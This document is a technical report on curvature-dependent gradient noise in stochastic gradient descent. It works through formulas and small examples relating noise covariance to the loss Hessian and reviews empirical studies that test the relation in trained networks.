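# Curvature-Dependent Gradient Noise in SGD and Related Optimisers

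## What are gradient noise, curvature and sharp minima?

Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training gradually adjusts a network's many numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Using every example at every step would take too long, so SGD takes a small random batch each time and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. This direction varies from batch to batch, and the variation is called gradient noise. The noise is often larger in some directions than in others. Researchers study this pattern because many different sets of weights can fit the training examples about equally well, and the noise may affect which of them training reaches.

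### The loss and the noise in its gradient

Write w for the list of all the weights and N for the number of training examples. The loss on example i, ℓᵢ(w), measures how badly the network with weights w does on that example. For a network that predicts house prices it might be half the squared difference between the predicted and the true price. The training loss is the average over all examples:

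L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of L, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so plain gradient descent steps the opposite way, by −η∇L(w). The learning rate η sets the length of the step. SGD does the same with a cheaper gradient, the average over B randomly drawn examples:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η g(k), where g(k) = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w(k)) over the examples in batch k

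Gradient noise is the difference ξ = g − ∇L between the gradient on the batch, g, and the gradient on the whole training set, ∇L. Its average over all possible batches is zero, because every example has the same chance of entering a batch. The noise can therefore affect training only through its spread.

A covariance matrix describes that spread. At a fixed w, the gradients of the single examples scatter around their average ∇L, and S is the covariance of this scatter:

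S(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L ∇Lᵀ

With two weights, S is a two-by-two table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two slopes across examples, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the slopes vary together. For any direction v of length one, vᵀSv is the variance of the gradients along v. The noise is isotropic if this variance is the same for every v, and anisotropic otherwise.

The batch gradient is an average of B such draws, and in an average the deviations of single examples partly cancel. The variance of an average of B independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by B, so the noise covariance is

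C(w) = S(w)/B

Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical size of the noise. The formula is exact when batches are sampled with replacement, so the same example can appear twice. For sampling without replacement, *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) replaces the factor 1/B with 1/B − 1/N. With N = 50,000 and B = 100, the two factors differ by 0.2%. The corrected factor falls to zero at B = N, because the batch is then the whole training set.

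Much of the theory also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, because averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, checked this on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits and found noise close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16. Şimşekli and colleagues had earlier reported much heavier tails. Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what was counted as a sample, since the earlier work pooled the values of different weights while they compared different batches. C = S/B holds whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

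### Curvature and three measures of sharpness

Take a loss with two weights, shaped like a long narrow bowl:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½ (10 w₁² + 0.1 w₂²)

The bottom of the bowl is at (0, 0). Moving one unit from there along w₁ raises the loss by 5, while moving one unit along w₂ raises it by 0.05. The lines of equal loss are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide. The bowl's curvatures are the second derivatives of L, which are 10 along w₁ and 0.1 along w₂.

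The Hessian H is the matrix of all second derivatives. For this bowl it has 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the bowl by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape, but the Hessian then has 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 off it, so no single entry gives either curvature. The eigenvectors of H still point along the bowl's two axes, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them, still 10 and 0.1. The theory is therefore stated in terms of eigenvalues rather than the second derivative for each weight.

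The Hessian H of a network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one direction. At a minimum w* the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement δ the loss is approximately L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ. A positive eigenvalue means the loss rises on both sides, and a zero eigenvalue means it is flat to this order, as along the bottom of a valley. A negative eigenvalue means the loss falls, so the point is not a minimum. Each example also has its own matrix of second derivatives, called its per-sample Hessian, and H is the mean of these N matrices.

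A sharp minimum is one with large curvature and a flat minimum one with small curvature. With many eigenvalues there are several ways to turn that into a number, and three of them recur:

- the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction;
- the trace of H, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues;
- the Frobenius norm of H, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

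For the bowl above, the largest eigenvalue is 10, the trace is 10.1 and the Frobenius norm is 10.0005, so the choice hardly matters. It can matter a lot in high dimensions. For example, one minimum might have a single direction of curvature 10 and be flat in all others, while a second has a thousand directions of curvature 0.1. The first is a hundred times sharper by the largest eigenvalue and about three times sharper by the Frobenius norm (10 against 3.2), but ten times flatter by the trace (10 against 100). Kamber and Parhi (2025) use the largest eigenvalue in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, and work through a case in which different notions of sharpness lead to misleading conclusions.

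Researchers have not settled on one measure of sharpness, so a claim that SGD "finds flat minima" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, remark that researchers chose many of the existing measures because they are easy to compute or useful in bounds on test error, and that it is unclear whether SGD responds to them at all. Their own stability analysis leads to the Frobenius norm. The trace is popular partly because it can be estimated quickly without finding any eigenvalue. It is reliable only where no eigenvalue is negative, because negative curvatures would cancel positive ones in the sum.

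### SGD as a differential equation

Discrete random steps are awkward to analyse. Much of the theory replaces them with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a continuous-time equation with a smooth drift and a random term:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √η C(w)^(1/2) dW

One SGD step corresponds to a time interval of length η, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 cover one unit of time. The term −∇L(w) dt moves the weights downhill by −η∇L over one step, as gradient descent does.

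The other term, √η C^(1/2) dW, adds random noise. Here dW is an increment of Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle jostled by its surroundings. In a short time dt, it gives each weight an independent Gaussian push with mean zero and variance dt. The matrix C^(1/2), which gives C when multiplied by itself, turns these isotropic pushes into pushes with covariance C dt. The factor √η scales them to match the noise in SGD. One SGD step corresponds to time η, so the pushes over that time have covariance η · C · η = η²C, the same as the covariance of the noise −ηξ in a real SGD step.

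Since C = S/B, the learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through the ratio η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that runs with the same ratio should behave alike, as long as the steps are small enough for the SDE to hold. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and once with both values five times larger. The two learning curves nearly coincided.

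Notation varies between papers. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, count one step as one unit of time, so η also multiplies the drift. They and Jastrzębski and colleagues write C for the covariance of a single example's gradient, which is S here. The SDE is an approximation for small steps and, as Schmid and Murray (2026) point out in *Stochastic learning flow*, lacks the instability that real SGD has at curvature 2/η.

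C is written as a function of w because the noise changes as the weights move. S summarises the single-example gradients, which depend on w. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) call such noise state-dependent in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. Both the size of the noise and the directions in which it is largest can change with w. Wu and colleagues note that this happens even in models that are linear in their weights, where H is the same everywhere.

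The extreme case is interpolation, in which the model fits every training example exactly. Every ℓᵢ then has zero gradient, so C is zero and there is no gradient noise, however sharply the loss curves around that point. Mandt and colleagues instead treat C as constant, which is reasonable when the weights stay in a region so small that C hardly varies.

### An example with two weights

Linear regression is the simplest model in which all these quantities have closed forms. Each example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 10 and 0.1. The label is y = w₁* x₁ + w₂* x₂ + ε, where w₁* and w₂* are the true weights and ε is Gaussian label noise with variance 1. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss on an example is half the squared error. The training set is very large, the batch size is B = 10 and the learning rate is η = 0.01.

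With δ = w − w* for the distance from the true weights, the training loss is

L(w) = ½ (10 δ₁² + 0.1 δ₂²) + ½

This is the same bowl as before, raised by ½ because no choice of weights can predict the label noise. Its Hessian's eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs, 10 and 0.1. Without gradient noise, each step would shrink δ₁ by 10% and δ₂ by 0.1%, so the error in w₁ would halve in about seven steps and the error in w₂ in about seven hundred.

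The gradient on one example is (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ − ε) times the vector (x₁, x₂). At the minimum, δ is zero and the gradient is −ε(x₁, x₂). Its covariance S is the label-noise variance, 1, times the covariance of the inputs, H, so the noise covariance is exactly proportional to the curvature. S has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and C = S/10 has 1 and 0.01. The noise in the batch gradient therefore has standard deviation 1 along the steep direction and 0.1 along the shallow one, and a single step at the minimum moves the weights by about 0.01 and 0.001 respectively.

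Away from the minimum the errors of the model itself add to the noise. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, give the covariance for Gaussian inputs and a very large training set. With E for the excess loss, L(w) minus its minimum, and label-noise variance 1, their result amounts to

S(w) = (1 + 2E) H + ∇L ∇Lᵀ

| Position | Excess loss E | Variance of batch noise, steep direction | Variance of batch noise, shallow direction |
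|---|---|---|---|
| At the minimum, δ = (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One unit up the steep side, δ = (1, 0) | 5 | 21 | 0.11 |
| One unit along the shallow side, δ = (0, 1) | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.012 |

The Hessian is identical in all three rows. One unit up the steep side, the noise variance is 21 times its value at the minimum in one direction and 11 times in the other, while one unit along the shallow side changes it by at most a fifth. Treating C as constant is reasonable near the minimum but not on the steep walls.

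Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, use the same kind of regression with infinitely many weights, but approximate the noise more roughly. Up to constant factors, their S equals H times the sum of the excess loss and the label-noise variance. In the two-weight example, the true S is between one and four times that product in every direction. This regression is a favourable case, however. Gross and colleagues found that when the training set is not much larger than the number of weights, the noise differs visibly from H even at the minimum of a linear model.

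### The claim about flat minima

This report examines the claim that, near a minimum, SGD's noise is larger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. As a result, the claim goes, SGD is more likely to leave sharp minima than flat ones and tends to end training in flat ones.

Researchers connected these ideas between 2017 and 2019. Mandt and colleagues showed that SGD with a constant learning rate, once it has settled near a minimum, wanders around it like a random process with a known distribution. They proposed tuning η and B so that this wandering approximates Bayesian inference. They modelled the loss as a quadratic bowl and C as constant, and did not assume that C resembles H.

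Jastrzębski and colleagues made the link to flatness by assuming that S and H are approximately equal at the end of training and measuring width by the trace of H. They derived that the ratio η/B governs the trade-off between the loss and the width of a minimum. In their experiments on small networks, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches from 25 to 1,000, the largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm of H were smaller when the ratio was higher. Luo and Wang (2020) later reported numerical results in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* suggesting that the relationship may not hold beyond the special case for which it was derived.

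Earlier work had asked how large the noise is. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, held its total size fixed and asked what difference its shape makes. They argued that noise aligned with curvature, meaning concentrated in the high-curvature directions, drives the weights out of sharp minima far more efficiently than isotropic noise of the same total size. Xie and colleagues then stated the relation between noise and curvature in its strongest form, C ≈ H/B near minima, for networks in general. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, accept that noise and curvature are related but argue that strict proportionality needs conditions that deep networks typically violate.

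## Why would the noise grow with curvature?

At the minimum of the two-weight regression, the noise variance in each direction was exactly proportional to the curvature in that direction. A short calculation gives the same result for other linear regressions. For networks, researchers rely on two arguments, one about probabilities and one about squared errors. The arguments give different constants of proportionality, and each depends on assumptions that trained networks can violate.

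### Linear regression

The model predicts wᵀx, and the loss on example i is ½rᵢ², where rᵢ = wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ is the residual. The gradient on that example is rᵢxᵢ and the Hessian is xᵢxᵢᵀ, so H is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. At the minimum ∇L is zero, so S is the average of rᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ. This is the same average as H, except that each term is weighted by its squared residual.

If the residuals are independent of the inputs and have variance σ², the average of rᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ is the average of rᵢ² times the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and so

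S = σ²H and C = σ²H/B

For the two-weight example, where σ² is 1, this is the C found earlier, with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal.

The noise grows with curvature because both depend on how much the inputs vary. If an input varies a lot, a small change in its weight changes the predictions a lot, so the loss curves steeply along that weight. The input also multiplies the residual in each example's gradient, so the gradients vary widely between examples along that weight.

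S is proportional to H in the two-weight example because the label noise is independent of the inputs. Suppose instead that the label noise has variance x₂²/0.1, which still averages 1. H stays the same, and so does the steep entry of S, at 10. But the shallow entry of S triples from 0.1 to 0.3, so the noise variances now differ by a factor of 33 while the curvatures differ by a factor of 100. For models with several outputs, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that proportionality holds when the label noise is equally large in every output and independent between outputs.

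The constant σ² also does not depend on curvature. Doubling the standard deviation of the label noise quadruples C but does not change H. Zhang and colleagues note that multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but S by 100. A formula with no free constant, such as C = H/B, can therefore hold only for losses with a fixed scale, such as log-likelihoods.

### Log-likelihood losses and the Fisher matrix

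Many networks output a probability p(y|x) for each possible label y, and training minimises ℓ = −log p(y|x) for the actual label. For classifiers this is the cross-entropy loss. Differentiating it twice gives, for any label,

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − ∇²p/p

We now average both sides over labels drawn from the model. Each label y has weight p(y|x), which cancels the division by p, so the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero. The average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over these labels is the Fisher matrix F, so F equals the average Hessian over the same labels.

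Training uses the actual labels, however. The average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ over them is the empirical Fisher. At a minimum it is the same matrix as S, because ∇L is zero, so C equals the empirical Fisher divided by B without any assumption about probabilities. The Hessian of the training loss is then

H = S − R, where R is the average of ∇²p/p over the training examples

If the actual labels follow the probabilities that the model assigns, R averages to zero over many examples. This gives C ≈ H/B, which Xie and colleagues used as the basis for their theory. Zhu and colleagues set out the steps in more detail, using five approximations and one exact equality, F = H, which holds for unlimited data at the true parameters. The approximations neglect the average gradient, replace unlimited data with the training set and assume that the current weights are close to the true ones.

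A classifier with one weight w illustrates the result. For input x, it assigns label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The log loss on an example with label y has gradient (p − y)x and second derivative p(1 − p)x², which doesn't depend on y. Half the examples have x = 1 and half have x = ½.

- If 90% of the labels are 1 in the x = 1 group and 75% in the x = ½ group, the weight w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 reproduces both percentages. S and H both equal 0.068.
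- If the percentages are 80% and 95%, no weight reproduces both. The minimum is still at w = ln 9, because the average gradients of the two groups cancel there, and H is still 0.068. But S is now 0.096, which is 40% larger.

The Fisher matrix F is 0.068 in both cases because it does not depend on the actual labels. Here F describes the curvature correctly, unlike the empirical Fisher.

### Where the Fisher argument fails

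Martens argued in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the empirical Fisher is much less useful than the Fisher as a measure of curvature. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, gave two conditions for the two matrices to agree at a minimum. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true label probabilities, and there must be enough data to find it.

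A model can be accurate without meeting the condition on label probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression, which implicitly assumes that both classes have the same covariance, to data that satisfied this assumption and data that violated it. The empirical Fisher matched the Fisher well at the minimum when the assumption held, but could be arbitrarily far off when it was violated. Yet the model classified at least 85% of the points correctly when the assumption was violated, against 73% when it held.

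Thomas and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample. They estimate the mean of data vectors by minimising the average of ½‖xᵢ − w‖², which is a log-likelihood loss for Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction. H is the identity matrix, so the curvature is 1 in every direction, while S is the covariance of the data. If the data have variance 10 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, the noise variances differ by a factor of 100 although the curvatures are equal, and collecting more data doesn't remove this mismatch.

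They also bound the gap between the matrices by the χ² divergence between the data distribution and the model's. This divergence sums (p_data − p_model)²/p_model over the labels and averages over the inputs. The gap is zero when the distributions agree. However, a few inputs can make the bound useless even when the average loss is low. If the model gives probability 0.001 to a label that always occurs for some input, that input contributes about 1,000 to the divergence but only 6.9 to the log loss.

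Large networks tend to fail the condition on the amount of data. They can represent almost any label probabilities, but they can also fit each training label separately. Their single-example gradients then approach zero, and so does S, while H generally does not. For example, suppose a two-class network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99. With respect to the network's output before conversion to a probability, the squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If all examples are like this one, C = H/B overstates the noise by a factor of about 100.

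Zhang and colleagues put the objection more strongly. Each training input has one fixed label, so a model that matched the data would have to give that label probability 1. With cross-entropy this happens only as the weights go to infinity, so they conclude that the Fisher approximation is invalid for any finite weights. This seems too strong as a general statement, because in the one-weight classifier above, many examples share each input and a finite weight matches their label frequencies. The objection does apply to a network that learns each image's label individually, which is the case that matters most in deep learning.

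### Squared loss in a network

A different argument avoids probabilities. Take a network with a single output f(x; w) and the loss ½rᵢ² with rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ. The gradient on an example is rᵢ∇fᵢ, where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i. In linear regression ∇fᵢ was simply xᵢ. The Hessian now has two parts:

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

The sum on the left is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. For squared loss, it is also the Fisher matrix. The sum on the right is the residual part, which comes from the curvature of the output and vanishes when the model fits every example.

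The noise contains the same products ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. Since rᵢ² = 2ℓᵢ,

S = (2/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, get from here to the Hessian in four steps:

1. They drop ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is small near a minimum.
2. They assume that an example's loss ℓᵢ is uncorrelated with its matrix ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, so that the average of the products is the product of the averages, L·G. They call this the decoupling approximation.
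3. They drop the residual part of H, citing earlier measurements in which it did not contribute to the largest eigenvalues.
4. They treat G as constant in the valley around the minimum w*.

The result is

C(w) ≈ 2L(w)·H(w*)/B

The noise now scales with the loss as well as the curvature. The formula is exact at the minimum of the linear regression, where 2L is σ², but less accurate further out. One unit up the steep side of the two-weight bowl, the loss is 5.5, and the formula gives noise variances of 11 and 0.11, while the exact values are 21 and 0.11. It underestimates the noise in the steep direction because examples with a large x₁ have both large errors and large gradients there, which violates decoupling. Wu and colleagues extended the exact result to all models that are linear in their inputs, including multi-layer linear networks. With Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, S = 2L·G +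 ∇L∇Lᵀ everywhere.

Mori and colleagues tested decoupling in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They compared the eigenvalues of the exact matrix, the average of ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, with those of L·G at the start of training and after 50 and 500 passes through the data. The two distributions agreed each time except among extremely small eigenvalues. This supports the approximation, though two matrices with the same eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors.

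They also compared the total noise (the trace of S) with the loss in two larger networks, a fully connected one trained on Fashion-MNIST (small clothing images) and a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10. The two fell roughly in proportion late in training, but not early on, because G was still changing.

The same relation held less cleanly with cross-entropy. The noise was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training and to its square once the loss was small. Mori and colleagues give what they call a crude argument for the middle stage: examples the network already fits add little to the loss or the noise, so both grow with the number of examples it still gets wrong. They don't explain the later stage, but the example with probability 0.99 suggests a reason. When the correct label has probability p close to 1, the loss and the curvature are both about 1 − p, while the squared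 gradient is about (1 − p)². The noise would then still be roughly the loss times the curvature, but because the curvature falls with the loss, the noise would be roughly proportional to the square of the loss.

Wu and colleagues write that the approximation behind the formula "cannot be true in general". Away from a minimum, H can have negative eigenvalues, and a covariance matrix cannot. They replace the formula with a weaker condition, a positive lower limit on

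μ = Tr(SG) / (2L‖G‖²)

where Tr is the trace and ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm. If S = 2L·G, then μ is 1. A lower limit on μ leaves the exact shape of the noise open but guarantees that a fair share of it, relative to the loss, lies in steep directions. Apart from the small ∇L∇Lᵀ term, such a limit exists whenever the output gradients have similar sizes across examples, with ∇fᵢᵀG∇fᵢ as the measure of size. If no example falls below half the average size, for instance, μ is at least ½. Assuming equal losses across examples would also work, but Wu and colleagues found that this never held in practice.

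### What happens at interpolation

At interpolation, the loss is zero and there is no gradient noise. The formula C = 2L·H/B correctly gives zero there, whereas C = H/B gives a positive value at any minimum with some curvature.

Noise reappears as soon as the weights move. At a small displacement δ from the minimum w*, the gradient on example i is approximately Hᵢδ, where Hᵢ is its per-sample Hessian, and the full gradient is Hδ. The noise in a batch is therefore the batch average of (Hᵢ − H)δ, and

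S ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (Hᵢ − H) δδᵀ (Hᵢ − H)

The noise comes entirely from differences between the per-sample Hessians. If all examples had the same Hessian, there would be no noise, however sharp the minimum. The variance also grows with the square of the displacement from the minimum.

Without label noise, the two-weight regression is an interpolating model, because the true weights predict every label exactly. At δ = (1, 0) the noise variances for B = 10 are 20 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the shallow one. At δ = (0.1, 0) they are a hundred times smaller. At δ = (0, 1) the weights have moved only along the shallow direction, but the noise is still mostly in the steep one, with variance 0.1 against 0.002. This is because the per-sample Hessian xxᵀ has an off-diagonal entry x₁x₂ that links the two directions. The entry averages to zero in H, but generally not in a small batch.

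If displacements are equally likely in every direction, the average S is proportional to the average of Hᵢ², minus H². In the example, its diagonal entries are in the ratio 201 to 1.02, so the noise variances differ by a factor of about 200 where the curvatures differ by a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar form for fully connected layers, C proportional to the average of Hᵢ², without assuming interpolation. They pair examples of the same class from different batches and convert the difference between their activations into an equivalent change of the weights. The average of Hᵢ² can grow faster than H, and in classifiers trained with cross-entropy they measured C ∝ H^γ with γ above 1.

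### Noise at different kinds of minima

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, argue that researchers should not use one formula for all minima. They work out the noise exactly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and let the weights keep moving as they do in real training. If V is the covariance of the weights around the minimum, the average noise covariance with label noise and unlimited data is

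C = (σ²H + Tr(HV)H + HVH)/B

The σ²H term is the noise at the minimum. The other two terms come from the model's errors while the weights are away from the minimum, and they depend on η and B through V. In the two-weight example, with η = 0.01 and B = 10, they add about 1% in the steep direction. With η = 0.05 and B = 1, the full formula gives variances of 30 in the steep direction and 0.20 in the other, while σ²H/B gives 10 and 0.1. The variance is therefore about three times as large in the steep direction and twice as large in the other.

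When the number of weights D is comparable to the number of examples N, the part of C that comes directly from label noise becomes σ²(1 − D/N)H/B, and it is zero if D is at least N. With two examples per weight, fitting absorbs half of the label-noise variance. This makes Kunstner and colleagues' requirement for enough data concrete. It also fits Gross and colleagues' finding that the noise and the Hessian differ visibly when the training set is small.

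**Noisy inputs.** If the recorded inputs contain errors, C has the same form as with label noise, except that σ² is replaced by a quantity that depends on the true weights and on the covariances of the clean inputs and of the errors. Input errors therefore change the strength of the noise even when the labels are exact.

Weight decay adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. The penalty's gradient, λw, is the same for every example, so it adds no noise by itself. But at the new minimum w*, the gradient of the data loss must cancel the penalty's gradient, so it equals −λw* and the model makes errors even without label noise. The noise then has a component along w*, which need not be a direction of high curvature.

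For nonlinear models with squared loss, Ziyin and colleagues derive approximate formulas for three cases, assuming that all examples have nearly the same loss. Without weight decay and with a positive loss at the minimum, they recover C ≈ 2L·H/B. With weight decay, the formula becomes C ≈ (2L·H − λ²w*w*ᵀ)/B, where L and H refer to the loss without the penalty. At a minimum with zero loss, C depends on V and vanishes when the weights stop moving. Xie and colleagues had used C ≈ H/B throughout, which implies that SGD can escape a sharp minimum even where the loss is zero and there is no noise.

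The approximate formula, however, gives the weight-decay term λ²w*w*ᵀ/B a minus sign, whereas the exact regression result gives it a plus sign. The signs differ because the approximation assumes that all examples have equal losses, but in Gaussian regression examples with larger gradients also tend to have larger losses. The discrepancy can be large. In the two-weight regression without label noise, with both true weights equal to 1 and λ = 0.1, the variance of single-example gradients along the shallow direction at the minimum is 0.0051, but the approximate formula gives 0.0001. In the steep direction the two agree to within 10%.

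### The assumptions side by side

In the table, σ² is the variance of the residuals, λ is the strength of weight decay, and all formulas apply near a minimum w*.

| Setting | Main assumptions | Noise covariance C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Residuals independent of inputs | σ²H/B |
| Log-likelihood loss | Labels follow the model's probabilities; many examples per weight | H/B |
| Squared loss in a network | Loss of an example uncorrelated with its output gradient; residual part of H negligible | 2L·H/B |
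| Squared loss with weight decay | Nearly equal losses on all examples | (2L·H − λ²w*w*ᵀ)/B, with L and H excluding the penalty |
| Interpolation, any smooth loss | Small displacement δ from w* | Average of (Hᵢ − H)δδᵀ(Hᵢ − H), divided by B |

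## Does measured noise follow the Hessian?

The formulas in the table depend on assumptions that may not hold for trained networks, so researchers have compared the noise and the Hessian directly. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so most measurements use small networks or a block of weights inside a larger one.

A typical comparison starts by computing H for the chosen weights and finding its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Along each eigenvector vⱼ, it records the curvature hⱼ and the variance cⱼ of the batch gradient. If the two are related by

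cⱼ = K·hⱼ^γ

then the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent γ is the slope of the line and K sets its height. Every formula in which C is proportional to H implies γ = 1, but the formulas differ in K, which is 1/B for log-likelihood losses and 2L/B for squared loss. A measurement can therefore confirm the slope and contradict the height, or the reverse.

### Early agreement in small networks

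Xie and colleagues tested C = H/B, the formula behind their theory, on a three-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST. They wrote both matrices in the basis of H's eigenvectors and plotted each entry of H between 0.0001 and 0.5 against the matching entry of C. In trained networks the correlation reached 0.999. They repeated the test on Avila, a small dataset of ten page-layout features from a medieval Bible, and found C ≈ 1.004 H/B. The relation held approximately even in untrained networks, especially in flat directions.

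The value 0.999 makes the result look stronger than it is. The upper cut-off removes every direction with curvature above 0.5. H is diagonal in its own eigenbasis, so the lower cut-off removes every off-diagonal entry, and the plot can't show correlations between the noise in different directions.

A high correlation between curvature and noise variance is also weak evidence for any particular exponent in the power law relating them. Suppose ten directions have curvature 0.5, ninety have 0.01 and nine hundred have 0.0001, and the noise variance is proportional to the curvature to the power 1.5. The correlation is still 0.999, because the ten steep directions dominate it. A proportional formula that is right for those ten overstates the noise in the nine hundred flattest directions by a factor of 71. Correlating the logarithms is even less informative about the exponent, since any exact power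 law with a positive exponent then has a correlation of 1.

The factor of 1.004 is more informative because it gives the height of the line. A classifier that had fitted each label individually would have a factor far below 1, as in the earlier example with probability 0.99. The Avila network had apparently not fitted its labels this way.

### The largest eigenvalues

This test omits the steep directions, which matter most for claims about sharp minima. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, called the omission a potentially serious flaw in the evidence for C ≈ H/B, including the evidence from Xie's own earlier paper. They computed the largest few thousand eigenvalues of C and H for a fully connected network and for LeNet, an early convolutional network, both on MNIST. In both trained and untrained networks, some of the largest eigenvalues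 of C differed from the corresponding eigenvalues of H by more than a factor of ten.

They also found that the eigenvalues of C followed a power law, with the k-th largest roughly equal to the largest times k^(−s). The exponent s was between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet and about 0.87 for the fully connected network. With s = 1.3, the tenth eigenvalue is a twentieth of the first and the thousandth is about one eight-thousandth. The power law passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in all the cases they tabulated, though only narrowly for the fully connected network.

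In the trained networks, the eigenvalues of H also followed a power law with a similar slope. If the eigenvalues of C fall as k^(−s) and those of H as k^(−t), then matching them by rank gives γ = s/t, so similar slopes mean that γ is close to 1. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the constant in C = H/B than against proportionality. But matching by rank assumes that C and H have the same eigenvectors in the same order, which the eigenvalues alone can't show.

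In untrained networks, C had a power-law spectrum and H did not. The shape of the noise spectrum therefore can't simply come from the curvature, at least early in training. Training on completely random labels left the shape almost unchanged. The largest eigenvalues of C fell in proportion to 1/B, as C = S/B requires.

A few eigenvalues often stood well above the power law, usually nine for datasets with ten classes. There were still nine when Xie, Tang and colleagues gave LeNet 100 outputs but kept the ten classes, so these large eigenvalues seem to reflect the classes in the data rather than the size of the output layer.

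The uneven spectrum also explains the heavy tails that Şimşekli and colleagues found when they pooled different weights, because some weights have much noisier gradients than others. In an untrained LeNet with 62,006 weights, the gradients of all the weights followed a power law within 82% of batches. The gradient of a single weight over many batches looked Gaussian for 67% of the weights and followed a power law for none.

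### Turning a change of example into a change of weights

Zhang and colleagues derived the relation between C and the average of Hᵢ² using a step they call activity-weight duality. Their derivation covers one fully connected layer with weight matrix W. The layer takes a vector a of inputs, called activities, and outputs Wa.

1. Take two batches and pair each example in one with an example of the same class in the other, choosing the pairs so that their activities differ as little as possible overall.
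2. For a pair with activities a and a + Δa, find the smallest weight change ΔW that has the same effect on the output as the change of activities, so that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa). The solution is ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖².
3. The rest of the network sees only the layer's output, and both examples have the same label. The loss on the second example with weights W therefore equals the loss on the first with weights W + ΔW.
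4. Differentiate this equality. To leading order, the two examples' gradients differ by HᵢΔW, where Hᵢ is the per-sample Hessian of the first example and ΔW is written as a vector.
5. Average over the pairs. The difference between two independent batch gradients has covariance 2C, which gives C in terms of the matrices Hᵢ.

For example, suppose a layer with one output has weights (2, 1), and the paired activities are (3, 4) and (3, 5). The outputs are 10 and 11. The smallest weight change that raises the first output to 11 is (0.12, 0.16), because 2.12 × 3 + 1.16 × 4 = 11.

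The last step needs two statistical assumptions. The weight changes for different pairs must be uncorrelated, and for each example they must be equally large, with variance τ², in all the directions in which that example's loss curves. Then

cⱼ ≈ (τ²/2B) × average of vⱼᵀHᵢ²vⱼ

hⱼ = average of vⱼᵀHᵢvⱼ

The curvature H is thus the average of the per-sample Hessians, while the noise is an average of their squares, so examples with large curvature count for more in the noise than in H.

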